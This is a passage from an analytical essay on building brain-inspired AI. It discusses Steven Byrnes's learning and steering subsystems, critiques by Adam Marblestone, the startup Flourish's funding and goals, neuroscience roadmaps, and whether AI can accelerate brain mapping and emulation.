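Byrnes accepts that the brain's machinery may be almost impossible to understand. He compares it to a circuit that Adrian Thompson produced in 1996 by using an evolutionary search to configure a chip. The circuit worked with only 37 logic gates, which seemed too few. It relied on electrical quirks of the chip and behaved differently on another, supposedly identical chip. Neurons have many more quirks for evolution to exploit. After decades of work, neuroscientists still can't fully explain how a few dozen neurons produce the rhythms of a lobster's stomach.

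But all the neurons produce is a rhythm, and Byrnes says he could write a program for that in one line. He argues more generally that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why it helps, then write ordinary code that does the same. He is most confident about the neocortex, which he sees as a fairly uniform system for learning, prediction and planning. He is less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem, which control instincts. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499, and there may be no simpler explanation for it.

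Byrnes guessed that engineers could turn their vague understanding of the neocortex into general AI "soon", perhaps within a few decades. He thinks this is compatible with the view of neuroscientists who expect understanding the brain to take centuries, because they want to explain every calculation and how cells perform it. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he compares building brain-like AI to training a convolutional network, which engineers can do without knowing what each of its millions of weights contributes.

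His later estimates are similar. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series halfway point*, Byrnes gives no probabilities and argues only that brain-like AI is plausible within the next few decades. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain and includes the cortex. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies instincts and rewards. Byrnes thinks that within a decade or two, researchers could plausibly understand the learning subsystem well enough to build brain-like AI, though it could take longer. He argues the same about understanding the steering subsystem, and about refining, scaling up and training the resulting algorithms.

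### What readers objected to

Byrnes claimed that the principles of human intelligence would be easier to understand than those of a 100-neuron worm. One commenter objected that he was holding the two to different standards, because he wanted only the algorithms of the human brain but every biological detail of the worm. Byrnes agreed that the human brain is far harder to understand by the same standard. He clarified that human intelligence is a known set of abilities, whereas a complete account of the worm would have to include every quirk that ever helped it survive.

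The same commenter thought brain-like AI would eventually need neuromorphic chips to be affordable and to fit inside robots. Byrnes replied that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much energy as a brain before its electricity cost as much per hour as a minimum-wage worker. That figure is roughly right, since a computer using 5,000 times the brain's 20 watts would draw 100 kilowatts, which costs $10 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The reply answers the objection about cost but doesn't address whether the computer would fit inside a robot.

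Another reader asked whether engineers needed much neuroscience, since psychology experiments can also show what the mind does. Byrnes answered that adults' behaviour mostly reflects what they have learned, and infants' behaviour mostly reflects instinct, so neither reveals much about the learning algorithm. He also said he knew of no convincing case of someone using psychology to find a successful algorithm without considering how the brain is built. Temporal-difference learning, which drew on conditioning experiments, comes close to being such a case.

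A harder problem for Byrnes is that engineers don't know the function of much of the cortex in enough detail to replace it with code. They can replace the lobster's neurons with one line because they already know that those neurons produce a rhythm. "Prediction and planning" describes what many AI systems already do, and it is too vague for an engineer to write code from. If researchers have to study a region's cells and wiring to discover its function, they will be doing the slow work that Byrnes hoped to avoid.

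His shortcut also makes biology less useful for narrowing the search for algorithms. If an engineer can specify a useful function and implement it in any convenient way, most facts about neurons rule nothing out. A brain-inspired route can go faster if it needs less neuroscience, but it also becomes more like ordinary AI research.

### Are the missing details the hard part?

Adam Marblestone largely accepts Byrnes's two-part picture of the brain, but expects slower progress. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he divides a learning system into its architecture, its learning rule and the training signals that determine its goals. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two, and expects neuroscience to offer something new on the training signals.

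These signals come from the steering subsystem, where Byrnes is least confident of finding tidy explanations. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different signals to different parts of the area where it learns about smells. If an AI system needs a similar collection of signals, researchers can't replace them all with one general principle.

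Byrnes's theory also has to explain how a fixed instinct can respond to a learned idea. The brainstem can't contain an inborn detector for "important scientist", but someone can feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of one. Byrnes proposes that parts of the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions. When a new idea reliably comes before a reaction such as shame, an assessor connects the two. Marblestone finds this promising but says that Byrnes hasn't fully worked out the biology or the algorithms. Testing the theory would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

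How much these details matter depends on what people want to build. Byrnes thinks general intelligence may require an inborn drive such as curiosity, at least early in training. He doesn't think it requires human social instincts, since some people who seem to lack them are highly capable. Engineers who want only capable AI could therefore leave out most of the steering subsystem. Those who want an AI system with human-like concern for others would have to understand much more of it, so the missing details could determine how fast they progress.

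### Building, debugging and training

Once researchers understand a principle, they can build a small system around it quickly. Within months of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's appearance, other teams produced a simpler model that worked better. But both models only solved puzzles, and a general system would need many parts to work together.

Debugging could take much longer. If a brain-inspired program fails, its designers may have misunderstood the brain, left out a necessary part or chosen poor settings. Liu's rotated model of the fly's motion circuit looked like a failure until it had the right settings. Designers without a known solution to compare with could easily abandon a good idea before finding the settings it needs.

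Training time depends on where the system learns. A program can practise in a simulation at many times normal speed, but a robot handling real objects can't. A thousand robots working for a week would together collect about 19 years of experience, although their designers would need a way to combine what each had learned.

### Current bets

The largest recent investment in this approach went to Flourish, a company founded in 2025 by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $2.5 billion and that Bezos provided about a fifth of the round. Flourish plans to run its own neuroscience lab with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, which also inspired Monty. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.

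Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) describes Flourish's goal as finding the brain's "core algorithm" and running AI on 20 to 50 watts, about as much as a laptop uses. As of June 2026, Flourish had not shown a working system that met this goal, and nobody knows whether the brain has a single core algorithm.

Meeting the power target would only partly test the idea. Flourish compares the brain with one server graphics card, which it says uses about 30 times as much energy. That implies about 600 watts for the card, so the target of 20 to 50 watts would be a 12- to 30-fold saving. But companies run leading models on many cards at once, so matching one card's performance wouldn't put such a model on a laptop. Flourish might also reach its target through better chips or ordinary engineering. To show that neuroscience made the difference, it would have to trace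 the saving to a discovery from its lab.

Flourish also plans to release a model that learns continuously on consumer devices, and is reportedly in talks with a chipmaker about a processor for it. SiliconANGLE describes the model as a nearer-term goal than the breakthrough. The first product may therefore rely mostly on existing ideas from neuroscience and engineering.

Astera's commitment of over $1 billion is larger but covers a decade. Public money is also going into mapping. A programme the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. But American neuroscientists can't count on steady support. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) found excitement about new tools alongside deep anxiety about funding cuts.

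Fellous and colleagues developed a roadmap for the coming decade from an August 2025 workshop with about 70 participants. Their plan doesn't depend on finding one core algorithm. They think researchers can now extract specific algorithms from brains because the field has a complete map of the fly's brain, probes that record thousands of neurons at once, and ways to switch chosen types of cell on or off.

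Since the first version of the roadmap appeared in April 2026, the clearest related progress has come from small experiments such as STRM. STRM fits the roadmap's general emphasis on working over several timescales.

### Could unconstrained AI make the brain-based route unnecessary?

If companies reach general AI by improving their current systems, nobody will need a brain-based route. Byrnes expects human-level AI to arrive before anyone can upload a human mind. He doubts that large language models will scale to true general intelligence, and expects AI researchers to converge on something like the brain's design. Marblestone points out that if Byrnes is wrong about language models, AI researchers will have little to learn from his theory of the brain.

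Emulation is more exposed to this risk because it will probably take longer. Some people hoped emulations could make advanced AI safer by giving machines human values or providing human-like minds to help oversee them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* therefore considers when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Schons began studying emulation mainly to reduce the risks of AI, but is now less sure it would help because AI is developing so fast. There would still be other reasons for emulation, such as testing treatments for mental illness on a computer.

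One commentator in The Transmitter predicts that AI will keep up with Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, while neuroscience will "slowly drift forward". Elsewhere, The Transmitter suggests that neuroscience could still help AI in the long term if current methods stall before reaching all the abilities people want.

### Could it speed neuroscience up?

AI has already sped up some of neuroscience. It helps with proofreading and, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, has cut the storage needed for brain images by a factor of up to 128. This matters because images of a whole mouse brain would fill about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and those of a human brain over 2,000 times as much.

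But once one step is faster, the others limit the pace. Suppose a mapping project takes ten years, with six for preparing and imaging tissue and four for tracing neurons. If AI makes tracing 80 times faster, the project still takes just over six years. Even instant tracing would save only another two and a half weeks. Bottlenecks like this are why Schons doubts that AI will speed up emulation as much as it has sped up software. Chemical reactions take a fixed time, equipment is expensive, and many of the skills take years of laboratory practice.

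AI could still help with the slower steps by designing better microscopes or choosing experiments that reveal more. It could help most with theory, which needs no new tissue. Language models already solve open problems in mathematics, and similar systems might find principles in existing brain data, although distinguishing a correct theory from one that merely fits the data would require experiments.

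Help from AI agents favours brain-inspired algorithms over brain emulation, because the agents can do much of the theory, building and debugging on a computer. But companies can use the same agents to improve transformers or search for designs unrelated to the brain. Faster research therefore won't necessarily help the brain-based route catch up.

Fellous and colleagues want alternatives to be ready whether current methods reach their limits in three years or in fifteen. Most of the programmes described here, including Flourish's five-year search, would need more than three years. Fifteen years would cover the ten-year roadmap from Fellous and colleagues and much of the period in which Byrnes thinks brain-like AI could plausibly appear. Schons's earliest date for a human emulation is later than that.
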